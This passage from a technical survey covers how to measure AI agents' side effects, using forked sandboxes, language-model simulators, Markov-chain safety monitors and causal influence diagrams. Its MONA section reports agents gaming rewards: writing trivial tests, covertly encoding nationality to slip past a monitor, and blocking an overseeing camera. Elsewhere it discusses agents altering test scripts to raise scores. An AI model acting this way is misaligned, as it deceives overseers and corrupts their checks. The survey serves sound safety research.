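| Open connections | Two copies hold the same end of a connection, and the remote server expects one client |
| Outside services | Both copies may change the same account |
| The real clock | A copy that starts late may find that two o'clock has already passed |
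| Mail already sent | The recipient has the message in both cases |
| People | They respond once, to whatever has reached them |

Engineers can deal with some of these problems. Running both copies at the same time, or giving each a simulated clock, keeps the nightly job on schedule. DeltaBox puts the agent's connections to its language model in a separate process, so forking the agent doesn't duplicate them.

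Outside services are harder to handle. Dong and colleagues distinguish requests that are safe to repeat, such as downloading a package, from requests that change something remotely, such as writing to a database. A remote write can be undone only if the service supports undoing it, for example by holding the write in a transaction that it can cancel. Another option is to delay the request until someone has decided which branch to keep. *ACRFence* (2026), a paper on security problems after a restore, identifies the difficulty as a case of the classic "output commit problem", in which restoring a program can't take back what it has already sent.

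Sometimes nobody knows whether a request took effect. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a runtime for long-lived agents that marks a request as unknown if a crash occurs before the result is confirmed, and does not blindly resend it. An evaluator who forks a sandbox while a request has this status doesn't know which state of the outside world the copies belong to.

### When a copy is faithful

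A no-op copy is faithful if the items being compared change in it the same way, or with the same probabilities, as they would have in the original container without the command. Whether making the copy is safe is a separate question, and *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check that exactly.

In one example, an agent has to buy a single laptop for a school. It saves a checkpoint, gets the school's approval and authorises payment to one supplier. It then restores the checkpoint to consider another supplier. The restored workspace has no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent might ask for approval again or pay twice.

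Their checker therefore works from a record that the agent cannot alter. The record shows which results the task requires, which calls refer to the same outside action, which authorisations have already been given, and which rules apply to calls in progress. The checker either finds every safe way to continue or proves that none exists. Zheng and colleagues also prove that a list of calls and authorisations isn't enough, because two records with the same lists can require opposite verdicts if they link the calls to different actions.

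"Safe" here means that no call breaks the policy and every required result can still be reached. A safe copy can still be unfaithful. Suppose the agent obtains an approval in the action copy, and the no-op copy later reaches the same approval call. Reusing the recorded approval is safe because it avoids a second request, but the no-op copy then contains an approval that exists only because of what happened in the action copy.

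Three conditions are together sufficient for a no-op comparison. First, the copies must include everything inside the sandbox that affects the compared items. Second, both copies must receive the same outside inputs until the horizon, except for responses to what each copy does. Third, nothing that one copy does outside the sandbox may affect the other copy. Zheng and colleagues' record helps with the third condition because it shows which calls refer to the same outside action. Downloading a package normally meets this condition because either copy can fetch the same file, but paying a supplier does not.

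Copying the sandbox does not copy the people who receive email from it. Suppose the agent in the action copy emails a customer at 1:52 to ask which rounding rule applies, and the customer files a ticket at 2:05. If the evaluator delivers the ticket to both copies, it cancels out of the comparison, although the email may have caused it. If the evaluator delivers it only to the action copy, the comparison attributes it to the agent, although the customer might have filed it anyway. The evaluator can't observe what the customer would have done without the email, because the customer has already read it.

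Blocking outgoing mail makes the experiment harmless but removes the effect the evaluator wanted to measure. The copies then differ by one entry in the outbox, whether the message asks a polite question or attaches the entire ticket history. The evaluator could read and judge the message, or have a language model play the customer, but neither would show how the real customer would react. Using a saved draft as the baseline doesn't help, because the customer's reaction to the sent message would still be unknown.

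### How long to run the copies

The horizon determines which delayed effects the comparison can detect. If the copies stop at 1:59, the comparison shows only the corrupted input file, but if they run until 2:10, it also shows the wrong report that the nightly job produced from that file. A much later horizon can miss the damage. If somebody repairs the input file the next day, the following night's job writes a correct report, and the final states may match even though people spent a day using wrong figures. Comparing the copies at several times, including just after each scheduled job, is therefore better than comparing them only at the end.

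Longer runs also use more compute and give outside events more time to make the copies inaccurate. For the coding agent, a sensible place to end the runs is shortly after the next nightly job, with outgoing mail treated separately.

Checking only the immediate result of each command isn't enough, because a command that is harmless by itself can prepare a harmful one. Zhao and colleagues found that agents still committed safety violations later in a task even when a sandbox had verified the predictions about individual actions.

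### What the agent does after the compared command

The result also depends on what the agent does between the command and the horizon. The simplest rule is that the agent does nothing more in either copy, as in Krakovna and colleagues' inaction rollouts. This isolates the command's effect, but it can exaggerate the harm. If the agent moves a configuration file at 1:50 and would have put it back at 1:55, stopping the agent after the move leaves the file in the wrong place when the job runs.

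Letting the agent continue in both copies avoids this but can hide the harm. Suppose the command deletes the ticket history. In the no-op copy, the agent still has the same task and reasons, so it may delete the history one minute later. The history would then be missing from both copies at 2:10, and the measured effect would be zero. The agent may also act differently in the two copies for no clear reason. *ACRFence* reports that language-model agents produced different tool calls after a restore, so some of the differences at 2:10 may come from later choices unrelated to the deletion.

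A fixed continuation, like π⁺ in the pricing scheme, gives both copies the same later commands. For example, the evaluator could run the test suite in each copy and then wait. This makes the comparison repeatable, but the measured effect depends on the continuation as well as the command being evaluated, so another continuation might give a different result.

An evaluator judging a whole task can avoid the choice by forking the sandbox once at the start. The agent completes the task in the action copy and never acts in the no-op copy. This corresponds to the inaction baseline, so the agent gets credit for putting the configuration file back. Offsetting isn't a problem if the evaluator only measures the result and never rewards the agent for a small difference. Comparing once also takes far fewer runs than comparing at every turn, but it can't identify which command caused a difference.

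For changes inside the coding agent's container, the verdict is **estimate**. If the copies are complete and the evaluator states the horizon and the continuation, repeated forks approximate how often each difference occurs, with a sampling error the evaluator can calculate. For the effects of mail and other outside actions, the verdict is **substitute**, because the evaluator can compare the messages the agent tried to send in each copy but can't observe how the recipients would have behaved without those messages.

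## Learned transition models: language models as simulators and chains estimated from traces

A forked container runs the real software, but it leaves out the customer who reads the agent's mail and the outside services the agent calls. A learned transition model might cover both, because it predicts the next state from examples or general knowledge, without anyone having to write the rules or copy the machine. Some evaluators use a language model to simulate the environment. Others estimate a table of transition probabilities from recordings of an agent at work.

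### Language models that play the tools

*Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (Ruan, Dong and colleagues, 2023) introduced ToolEmu, an early system of this kind. When an agent calls a tool, GPT-4 writes the tool's reply from a description, so no working tool is needed. An adversarial version of the emulator searches for circumstances in which the agent is likely to do harm, and another language model evaluates the record of the run. The researchers wrote 144 test cases for 36 sets of tools. Human reviewers judged that 68.8 per cent of the failures ToolEmu found could really happen.

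For this purpose, a plausible reply is often good enough. If an agent sends money to the wrong account, the mistake counts even if a real bank would have worded its confirmation differently. An impact measure requires a more accurate simulator, because it compares the state after the action with the state after doing nothing, and the simulator has to predict correctly the fields that differ between them.

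Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, a survey of what they call text world models, that research on such simulators has grown quickly since 2025. In some systems the language model predicts the next state itself, and in others it writes a program that computes it. A correct program would be an explicit model, which the safety definitions require. But for a Linux container, the program would have to reproduce the behaviour of existing software that an evaluator can simply run.

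### Predicting a single step

EnvSimBench measures how well language models predict states when given nearly all the information they need. Liu and colleagues took 400 single steps from 167 tool environments and, for each one, gave the model the complete current state, the tool call and the tool's source code. The model had to write the tool's reply and list every change to the state. A program then applied those changes to the old state and counted the prediction as correct only if the whole result matched the state the real code had produced.

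The test covered seven models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. A later repeat used a larger set with 100 steps for each number of changes.

| Fields changed | Steps in the main set | Correct next state, range over models | Correct next state in the larger set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 99–100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 25 | 36–72% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 25 | 8–28% | 22–39% |
| 3 | 50 | 24–36% | 0–30% |
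| 4 | 50 | 6–30% | 11–19% |
| 5 | 50 | 0–4% | 1–6% |
| 6 | 50 | 0–8% | 3–9% |
| 7–12 | 50 | 4–28% | 0–24%, depending on the count |

The models were right on 10 to 23 per cent of all 300 steps in the main set that changed something. A program that always answered "no changes" would score 100 per cent in the top row, so the near-perfect scores there are less impressive than they look.

These figures come from models answering without extended reasoning. With reasoning, accuracy on state-changing steps ranged from 19.0 to 24.7 per cent. DeepSeek-V3.2, the weakest model, improved from 10 to 19 per cent, and no other model's score changed by more than 2.4 percentage points. Liu and colleagues don't break these results down by the number of fields changed, so reasoning may still help with steps that change certain numbers of fields. They also trained a small model on 6,230 examples from other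 environments. It correctly predicted 44 per cent of three-field changes and 40 per cent of four-field changes, better than any of the seven models, but only 2 per cent of five-field changes.

With 50 steps, a score of 4 per cent means two correct answers. Some of the groups above seven changes contain only four to six steps, so one step moves the score by 17 to 25 percentage points. The larger set makes the low accuracy at five changes more credible. In that set, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 5 per cent at five changes, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.8 to 10.2. The intervals are too wide to rank the models.

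The number of changed fields is also only a rough guide to difficulty. Several different changes in different places are much harder to predict than one change repeated many times. Accuracy rises again at seven changes because some calls repeat the same change. For example, one call blocks ten consecutive dates in a property's calendar, and six models predicted all ten entries correctly.

Exact matching can also be too strict. Among the wrong predictions for steps with three or more changes, 23 to 28 per cent involved a value that exists only once the code runs, such as a timestamp. In one case, checking a login code changed five fields, and Qwen3.5 identified all five but gave a time that was 34 seconds off. An evaluator who ignores timestamps would accept that answer. Still, about three-quarters of these wrong predictions involved no such value. The seven models are no longer the newest,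 and later ones may do better.

### What the simulators leave out

The models' errors tend to make the tool's effects look smaller. When the models wrongly predicted a step with three or more changes in which the real tool created a new record, they left out that record in 68 to 79 per cent of cases. They omitted changes to existing records much less often. For steps with five or more changes, many predictions listed none.

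The models also invented reasons to refuse valid calls. In one example, a user submitted three wildlife observations made about 11.6 days apart. DeepSeek-V3.2 rejected all three as duplicates made within one minute, and three other models rejected them for invalid latitudes, though the latitudes were valid. Like an omission, an invented refusal leaves the simulated state unchanged.

Some simulations include invented changes. When asked to simulate an analysis of Toyota shares, DeepSeek-V3.2 added a complete analysis of Sony. Liu and colleagues don't report whether omitted changes outweigh invented ones overall, but the high rate of omitted records suggests that the simulated effects are usually too small.

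The predicted tool reply is often right even when the predicted state is wrong. On five-field changes, 73 to 90 per cent of the answers with the wrong state from DeepSeek-V3.2, GLM-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still contained exactly the right reply. A reader of the transcript would see "equipment returned" and have no reason to suspect that the log entry was missing.

### Longer simulated runs

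A simulator that runs for many steps usually starts each prediction from its own previous one. If each step is correct with probability 0.95 and the errors are independent, the probability that 20 steps are all correct is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36

If a simulator is 99 per cent accurate per step, 82 per cent of 20-step runs would contain no errors. Over 117 turns, the average for a Terminal-Bench task, that falls to 31 per cent. These figures assume that errors are independent. In practice they aren't, since one wrong state can cause further mistakes, while some mistakes never affect anything later.

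Training on the environment helps a lot. In *From Word to World*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on tens of thousands of recorded runs from text environments, then tested them on single predictions and whole runs. For the whole runs, an agent performed a task inside the simulator, and the researchers replayed its actions in the real environment. The consistency ratio is the success rate of these replays divided by the agent's normal success rate. The table shows their results for a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B, with the ratio averaged over seven agents.

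| Environment | Next observation exactly right | Consistency ratio |
|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 99.9% | 0.96 |
| SciWorld (science experiments) | 98.6% | 0.91 |
| TextWorld (text games) | 70.6% | 0.92 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 79.1% | 0.67 |

These scores are far higher than those on EnvSimBench, partly because the tasks differ. Li and colleagues' simulator was trained on thousands of runs of the same environment, and it had to predict only the text an agent would see, not every field of the state. Without such training, the best model they tried reached 77 per cent in ALFWorld when given three examples.

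The consistency ratio also measures only whether tasks succeed. A simulator that failed to record broken vases could still have a ratio of 1, as long as the agent never needed a vase. And because the ratio compares two overall success rates, it can be 1 even if the two rates come from success on different tasks.

Consistency was lower for agents that behaved differently from GPT-4o, which produced the recorded runs. For the weaker GPT-4o-mini, the ratio in WebShop was 0.16. In SciWorld, its ratio was 0.49 with a simulator trained on 4,000 GPT-4o runs and 0.81 with one trained on the same number of runs from four different agents. But the mixture lowered the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0.87 to 0.75. This dependence on the training data is a problem for safety testing, where the behaviour of most interest is often rare in the recordings.

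A simulator can still help check whether an action will have its intended result. In WebShop an agent can't undo a purchase, so Li and colleagues let agents simulate the checkout first and buy only if the simulator predicted success. With up to two checks per task, the success rates of all seven agents rose by between 1 and 15.6 percentage points.

Later work reduces the compounding of errors. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of simulating ten steps. A recursive model feeds each predicted state into the next prediction. Their own model reads the starting state and all ten actions at once and writes a list of small edits, which ordinary code then applies. On CEO-Bench, a simulated business, the recursive model's score fell from 92.2 out of 100 at one step to 72.2 at ten, while the new model's fell from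 93.8 to 81.7. Inserting a false fact into the starting state, a loss of $5,000 a week, lowered the recursive model's score by 11.1 points on average and the new model's by 1.7.

### The difference between two simulated runs

Suppose the coding agent closes ticket 212 in the ticket database, and the software makes five changes. The user has authorised everything that belongs to closing this ticket. The evaluator wants to know what else the command did, so a language model simulates one run with the command and one without it. The values in the simulated column are invented, but they follow the pattern Liu and colleagues found.

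| Field | Real change | Simulated change | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status of ticket 212 | Open to closed | Open to closed | Yes |
| Closing time | Empty to 14:05:12 | Empty to 14:05:00 | Yes |
| Customer's number of open tickets | 3 to 2 | 3 to 2 | Yes |
| Linked ticket from another customer | Open to closed | None | No |
| Survey email in the outbox | New entry | None | No |

The simulated run without the command correctly leaves all five fields unchanged. The simulated runs therefore differ by three changes, all authorised, while the real runs differ by five. The simulator predicted 60 per cent of the changes but missed both side effects, and its reply, "Ticket 212 closed", was correct.

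More generally, suppose a command causes m side effects, the simulator reproduces each with probability q, and it invents f further ones on average. The expected number of side effects in the simulated difference is

q · m + f

For a harmless command, m is 0, and f is close to 0 because the models rarely predict a change when nothing changes. If q is 0.3 and f is 0, the ticket command has an expected measured impact of 0.6 instead of 2. Running the simulation 1,000 times would give a precise estimate of 0.6, but it would not bring the estimate closer to 2, because the error comes from the simulator and not from sampling. More runs of a real fork would bring the estimate closer to the true value.

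So the measured impact is about right for harmless commands and too small for harmful ones. An agent that chose commands by the simulated difference would favour those whose side effects the simulator fails to predict. This is worse than the errors that learned Q-values tend to produce in AUP, which inflate the penalty and make the agent too cautious.

Where real forks are available, using them directly is simpler than measuring q on them and dividing by it to correct the bias. The value of q probably differs between tools and between kinds of side effect, and an expected value of 0 remains 0 after division.

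Comparing simulated runs can miss delayed effects entirely. In the container, the nightly job runs without any tool call. If the simulator omits the job from both runs, both still contain yesterday's report, and a file that the agent corrupted at 1:50 appears to have no effect on the report.

Wang and colleagues tested how well simulators distinguish between alternative futures. They split a company's history on CEO-Bench into three branches, such as aggressive growth and cost cutting, and asked each model to predict the outcome of one branch from the actions taken in it. They measured how much closer the prediction was to its own branch than to the others, and subtracted the same measure for a forecasting program that had no information about which branch it was in. Two models that predicted directly from the history did worse than this program, although their average accuracy scores were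 81 and 82 out of 100. The model that writes edits did better than the program (p < 0.001). This is one benchmark, but it shows that a simulator can predict the general level of outcomes fairly well and still be useless for measuring the effect of an action.

All these tests had a real outcome to compare with. A customer's reaction to an email has no such reference, and Liu and colleagues warn that their results need separate validation in environments that lack one.

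### Markov chains estimated from recorded runs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, predict a few chosen facts instead of a whole state. Their system learns from recorded runs how likely an agent is to end up in an unsafe state, and intervenes when the risk gets too high. It works as follows:

1. An expert chooses yes-or-no facts, called predicates, and marks some combinations as unsafe. Each moment of a run becomes a list of these facts.
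2. The system counts how often the agent moved from each combination to each other one.
3. It turns the counts into a Markov chain, a table of probabilities in which the next state depends only on the current one.
4. During a new run, it calculates the probability of never reaching an unsafe state and intervenes if that probability is below a threshold θ.

For the third step, the estimated probability of moving from state i to state j is

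P(j | i) = (nᵢⱼ + 1) / (nᵢ + kᵢ)

Here nᵢⱼ is the number of observed moves from i to j, nᵢ is the total number of observed moves from i, and kᵢ is the number of moves from i that the expert considers possible. Adding 1 to each count gives possible but unobserved moves a nonzero probability.

Suppose 30 recorded runs of the coding agent produced these counts:

| From | To repository | To ticket database | To tickets deleted | To finished |
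|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working in the repository | 262 | 10 | 0 | 28 |
| Working in the ticket database | 8 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

Let p be the probability that the agent eventually deletes the tickets if it is now in the database, and r the same probability if it is now in the repository. Ignoring steps where the agent stays in place, the raw counts give p = 0.2 + 0.8r and r = (10/38)p, so p = 0.25 and r = 0.07. The value of r matches the two deletions in 30 runs. Adding 1 to the count of each move that occurred raises p to 0.31 and r to 0.09. With these estimates and θ = 0.9, the monitor does not intervene while the agent works in the repository, where the probability of remaining safe is 0.91. It intervenes as soon as the agent enters the database, where the probability is 0.69.

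### How many runs the error bound needs

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues also give an error bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimated probability of staying safe is within ε of the true one, provided that the recordings contain enough visits to every state. They take the required number of visits to state i from earlier work on Markov chains:

nᵢ ≥ (1.1B)² · (2/ε²) · ln(2|S|/δ) · [¼ − (maxⱼ |½ − nᵢⱼ/nᵢ| − ⅔ε)²]

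|S| is the number of states, and B measures how much a small error in one transition can change the long-run result. With ε at 0.1, δ at 0.05 and B at 1, the lowest value the researchers measured in their household tasks, the ticket database in the example would need 171 visits. The recordings contain 20. If B were 10, it would need about 17,000.

In their experiments, the researchers calculated that they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs for the household tasks. For self-driving cars, B was between 10⁷ and 10⁸, so they used plain frequencies and a weaker guarantee that covers one property at a time, which required 185 to 1,016 runs. They recorded only 30 runs for each task or scenario, which they say was too few to certify the models.

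The monitor was still useful in simulated household tasks with a GPT-4o-mini agent, where it either stopped the run or added a warning to the agent's prompt.

| Intervention in the household tasks | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Warning, θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |
| Stop, θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Stop, θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |

The driving results depended heavily on the threshold. With θ at 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of every violation between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead. With θ at 0.5, it raised false alarms on 75 per cent of the safe drives, and at 0.7 on all of them.

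### Why the chain describes only one policy

The chain contains no actions. It mixes the environment's transition model T with the policy π of the agent in the recordings:

P(s′ | s) = Σ π(a | s) · T(s′ | s, a), summed over all actions a

In the example, the agent moved from the ticket database to the deleted state in 2 of 20 steps. It may have typed a delete command in a tenth of its steps there, and the command always worked. Or it may have run the same harmless-looking command every time, and a fault in the database deleted the tickets in a tenth of the cases. The chain is the same either way, but never typing the delete command would prevent the deletions only in the first case.

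The chain therefore can't supply the quantities that impact measures need. Relative reachability and AUP both depend on the best available policy and on what happens if the agent does nothing, and recordings of an agent that was always acting don't contain that information. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues call their framework "policy-agnostic" because it works with any kind of agent, but each chain has to come from recordings of the agent it will monitor, so a new version of the language model needs new recordings. The monitor's warnings also change how the agent behaves, so after a warning the chain no longer describes quite the same policy.

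One could also record the actions and estimate a separate row of probabilities for each action in each state. This would give a small transition model, but it would need many more runs, including runs with actions that the agent seldom chooses. The abstract states would also still cause the problem that relative reachability had with the package server. If the agent deletes tickets mainly when the disk is nearly full, and no predicate records disk space, the same abstract state is safe on one day and dangerous on another. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues note that their error bound doesn't cover such mistakes in choosing predicates.

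### The world model inside a capable agent

The agent may already contain the missing transition model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General Agents Contain World Models* that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its choices determine an approximate transition model of its environment, which can be worked out by querying the agent.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose an action a in state s leads to s′ with an unknown probability P. The evaluator offers the agent a choice between two goals: repeat the action n times and see s′ at most k times, or repeat it n times and see s′ more than k times. The agent's opening move shows which goal it has chosen. By raising k until the agent changes its choice, the evaluator finds roughly the middle of the distribution of outcomes, and k/n at that point is an estimate of P. If the agent's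 success rate on every such goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible rate, the error is at most about

√(2P(1 − P) / (n(1 − δ)))

With P at 0.1, n at 100 and δ at 0.1, the bound is 0.045. For a rare side effect with P at 0.001, it is 0.0047, nearly five times the probability itself. The bound does not apply to agents that look only one step ahead, since they can do well on immediate goals without knowing the transition probabilities.

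The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states and fixed rules, that the agent sees the whole state, and that the agent can always get from any state to any other. The container violates the last two assumptions, because the agent can't see every process and file at once and can't take back a message that a customer has read. The theorem also makes a demanding assumption about the agent, which must perform well on every goal in the class, including odd ones such as "make the test fail at most 12 times in 100 attempts".

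Even if all the assumptions held, the evaluator would have to repeat the procedure for each combination of state, action and next state, which is infeasible in a container. For a few selected transitions, it would be quicker to restore the container and run the action 100 times. The method also relies on the agent pursuing the offered goals honestly, which an evaluator may not want to assume.

EnvSimBench doesn't contradict the theorem, because a model may act on knowledge that it can't write out as a complete list of state changes, and the seven models may not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem is mostly useful to an evaluator for inferring that an agent must do poorly at some multi-step goals if its choices imply badly wrong transition probabilities.

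### Verdicts for the container

A language model that simulates the coding agent's container is a **substitute**. The difference between two simulated runs measures what the model predicts the command will change, and this difference is likely to be too small when the command has side effects. The substitute could become an estimate in a narrow text environment if somebody measured the simulator's errors on side effects. Next-step accuracy and the consistency ratio don't measure those errors.

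A Markov chain estimates how likely this particular agent is to reach an unsafe state, if the predicates capture everything relevant and there are enough recordings to satisfy the error bound. Thirty runs are too few. For relative reachability or AUP, the chain is only a substitute, because it describes what the agent usually does and those measures depend on what it could do.

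## Control incentives read off a causal influence diagram

A causal influence diagram shows which variables can influence which others. Unlike an impact measure, it doesn't require transition probabilities or runs from which to estimate them. The diagram alone is sometimes enough to prove that an agent has nothing to gain by interfering with something, such as the ticket database. However, the proof works only where an influence is missing, and few influences are missing in a Linux container.

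### The path criterion

A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. A decision node stands for the agent's choice, a utility node for something the agent tries to maximise, and a chance node for any other relevant variable. An arrow usually means one node can directly influence another, but an arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. The arrows never form a loop.

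Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, study diagrams with a single decision. Choosing a whole policy can count as one decision, so one such diagram can cover an entire run of the coding agent. They prove that a diagram admits a control incentive on a variable X if and only if a directed path runs from the decision D through X to a utility U:

D → … → X → … → U

"Admits" is weaker than "has". An agent has a control incentive on X if its expected utility depends on how its decision affects X. To check this, one takes an optimal policy and lets X have the value it would have had under some other decision d, while the rest of the decision's effects stay as they were. The incentive exists if, for every optimal policy,

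E[U with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

Suppose old tickets take up disk space that the tests need for temporary files. The agent corrects the rounding and can also delete the tickets.

| State of the disk | Average score if the agent deletes the tickets | Average score if it keeps them |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly full | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Half empty | 0.9 | 0.9 |

When the disk is nearly full, the best policy deletes the tickets and scores 0.9. If the tickets were still there and everything else were unchanged, the average score would be 0.5, so the agent has a control incentive on the tickets. When the disk is half empty, the tickets make no difference, so the agent has no such incentive. Both cases fit the same diagram, which has a path from the commands through the tickets to the score. The diagram admits a control incentive because at least one set of probabilities on it, the one for the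 nearly full disk, produces that incentive. An earlier preprint, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), calls such a diagram "compatible with" a control incentive.

A missing path rules out the incentive. If no path leads from the decision to X, then X has the same value whatever the agent decides. If no path leads from X to a utility, changing X leaves every utility unchanged. In both cases the two expectations are equal. Conversely, whenever a path exists, some choice of probabilities produces the incentive. For example, each variable on the path can copy the one before it, so that the utility depends on the decision only through X.

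A missing path therefore rules out an incentive whatever the probabilities are, but a path shows only that an incentive is possible. The criterion also can't rank incentives by size, since it treats a variable that changes the score by 0.4 the same as one that changes it by 0.0001.

An agent can still cause harm without a control incentive, because Everitt and colleagues deliberately leave side effects out of the definition. If the tickets have no influence on the score, the coding agent has no control incentive on them, but it could still erase them by running a careless clean-up command.

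### Four variables in the container

A small diagram of the container has one decision, the agent's commands, and four variables: the program, the test script, the tickets and the score. The score is the utility. A read-only mount lets programs in the container read a directory's files but not change them. The table lists the arrows and what happens to each if the engineers mount the test script read-only.

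| Arrow | How the influence works | With the test script read-only |
|---|---|---|
| Commands → program | The agent edits the source files | Remains |
| Commands → test script | The agent can edit the script | Removed |
| Commands → tickets | The agent can delete tickets | Remains |
| Program → test script | The tests run the program, whose code could overwrite the script | Removed |
| Program → score | The tests check the program's output | Remains |
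| Test script → score | The script computes the score | Remains |
| Tickets → score | The tickets take up disk space that the tests need | Remains |

Before the mount, all four variables lie on a path from the commands to the score, so the diagram admits a control incentive on each of them. The mount removes both arrows into the test script, so the commands can no longer affect it and the criterion rules out an incentive to control it. The diagram still admits a control incentive on the program, which is appropriate because the designers want the agent to change the program.

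The engineers could exclude the tickets with a second read-only mount, which would remove the arrow from the commands to the tickets. Or they could store the tickets on a separate disk, which would remove the arrow from the tickets to the score as long as the tests don't read the tickets. With a separate disk, the agent can still close a resolved ticket but has no reason to delete tickets to free up space.

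The diagram is this informative only because it has few variables. A real container also has an interpreter, libraries, configuration files, environment variables and background processes. With enough permissions, a shell command can change almost any of them, and almost any of them can affect the score. For example, a different library version may change how a number rounds, and a runaway process may make a test time out. A diagram that included all of these variables would need arrows for nearly all of these effects, and the criterion would admit a control incentive on nearly every variable.

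If n variables lie between the commands and the score and every possible arrow is present, there are 2ⁿ paths, and half of them pass through any given variable. With 20 variables, that is 524,288 paths out of about a million. Removing the control incentive on a variable requires breaking every path through it. A read-only mount does this for a file by removing all arrows into it at once, whichever program would have written to it.

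The read-only mount protects only the script's contents. The agent may still be able to replace the interpreter that runs the script, which would change the score through a path the small diagram omits. If the node had stood for "everything that computes the score", mounting one file read-only would not have removed the node's incoming arrows. The engineers also have to make sure the agent's account cannot remount the directory as writable.

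### A diagram of the training procedure

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma et al., 2025) applies the criterion to language models without diagramming the environment's internal structure. It aims to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. For example, a coding agent might weaken the tests in one step so that it can pass them in a later one.

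Ordinary reinforcement learning trains each action on all the rewards that follow it:

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

MONA, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", trains the action at step i only on

rᵢᴵ + rᵢᴬ

Here rᵢᴵ is the immediate reward and rᵢᴬ is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways the overseer expects to be useful.

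The diagram has one node for the whole state after each action:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → s_T

An arrow also runs from each state to the reward at that step. According to the theorem, an ordinary agent choosing aᵢ has a control incentive on every state and reward from step i onward. A MONA agent has one on sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ, but not on any later state or reward.

The proof applies the path criterion to ordinary training and then to MONA. Under ordinary training, every later reward is a utility, and the chain of states leads to each of them. Under MONA, the only utilities for aᵢ are rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ. The action still influences later states and rewards, but no path leads from them to either utility. The criterion fully proves the theorem's claims that an incentive is absent, which matter more for safety. For the incentives the theorem says are present, it proves only that the diagram admits them, not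 that the agent has them.

The proof doesn't depend on what happens inside a state. In the chain, each state can already influence the next, and a single node can contain a near-complete graph of files. The paths are missing because of the training procedure, in which the designers decide which rewards update which actions. Everitt and colleagues likewise note that causal relationships often follow directly from design choices.

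The overseer's approval must not depend on what happens later, because that would create a path from later states to a utility. The overseer may predict an action's result but shouldn't wait to see it before deciding whether to approve the action.

### Experiments with MONA

Farquhar and colleagues built three tasks that an agent could hack over several steps. In each task, ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in which of those rewards trained each action.

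In the first task, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model scored the tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers trained each kind of agent on 649 problems with ten random seeds and used 500 problems for evaluation. After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to write trivial tests. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times with an already sorted list, and its program returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent earned less measured reward, but its code did better on separate, high-quality tests. The prompt told both agents to be bad programmers so that training had something to improve, which makes the result less representative of ordinary coding agents.

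In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, and then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. Discrimination earned more reward in the invented data because nationality predicted the "correct" decision every time, while whether income exceeded expenses predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The reward was 1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

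MONA agents reached roughly that limit, and ordinary agents exceeded it. A monitor that looked for mentions of nationality almost never flagged either kind. The ordinary agents had learned to encode nationality in the tone of the summary, describing the same finances less favourably for English applicants than for Welsh ones. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, the ordinary agents' scores fell sharply, while the MONA agents' scores stayed about the same. The pattern held over five seeds.

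The third task was a gridworld where the agent earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the episode after the first box, unless the agent blocked its view with another box. Agents that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera, but MONA agents did not. The researchers also started a MONA agent from a policy that always blocked the camera, and it learned to stop, so MONA had changed what training rewarded rather than just keeping the agent from discovering the trick.

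Another experiment confirmed the need for the restriction on approval. In the loan task, the researchers replaced the overseer's judgement with the result of a frozen model's decision based on the summary. The MONA agent then learned to encode nationality as well. Approval now depended on a later outcome, which restored the path the diagram was supposed to exclude.

The theorem doesn't cover hacks completed in one step. In the programming task, MONA would not discourage an agent from hard-coding the expected outputs when it wrote the program. If the coding agent rewrites the test script and runs it in a single command, the score arrives at the same step as the action. Farquhar and colleagues recommend steps small enough for the overseer to evaluate.

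The theorem also describes what training rewards, but a trained model may do something else. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a myopic agent can set up a hack by accident, and that a model can have goals that did not come from this training. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, because an agent that learns only strategies the overseer understands may perform worse. Their experiments support the method in small tasks built to contain a hack, but don't measure how often it would help in longer coding runs.

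### Finding the arrows by experiment

Outside the training procedure, somebody has to find out which arrows exist. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes doing this by intervening on mechanisms. A variable's mechanism is the rule by which it depends on the variables that directly influence it. The proposal starts from the idea that agents would change their policy if their actions influenced the world differently.

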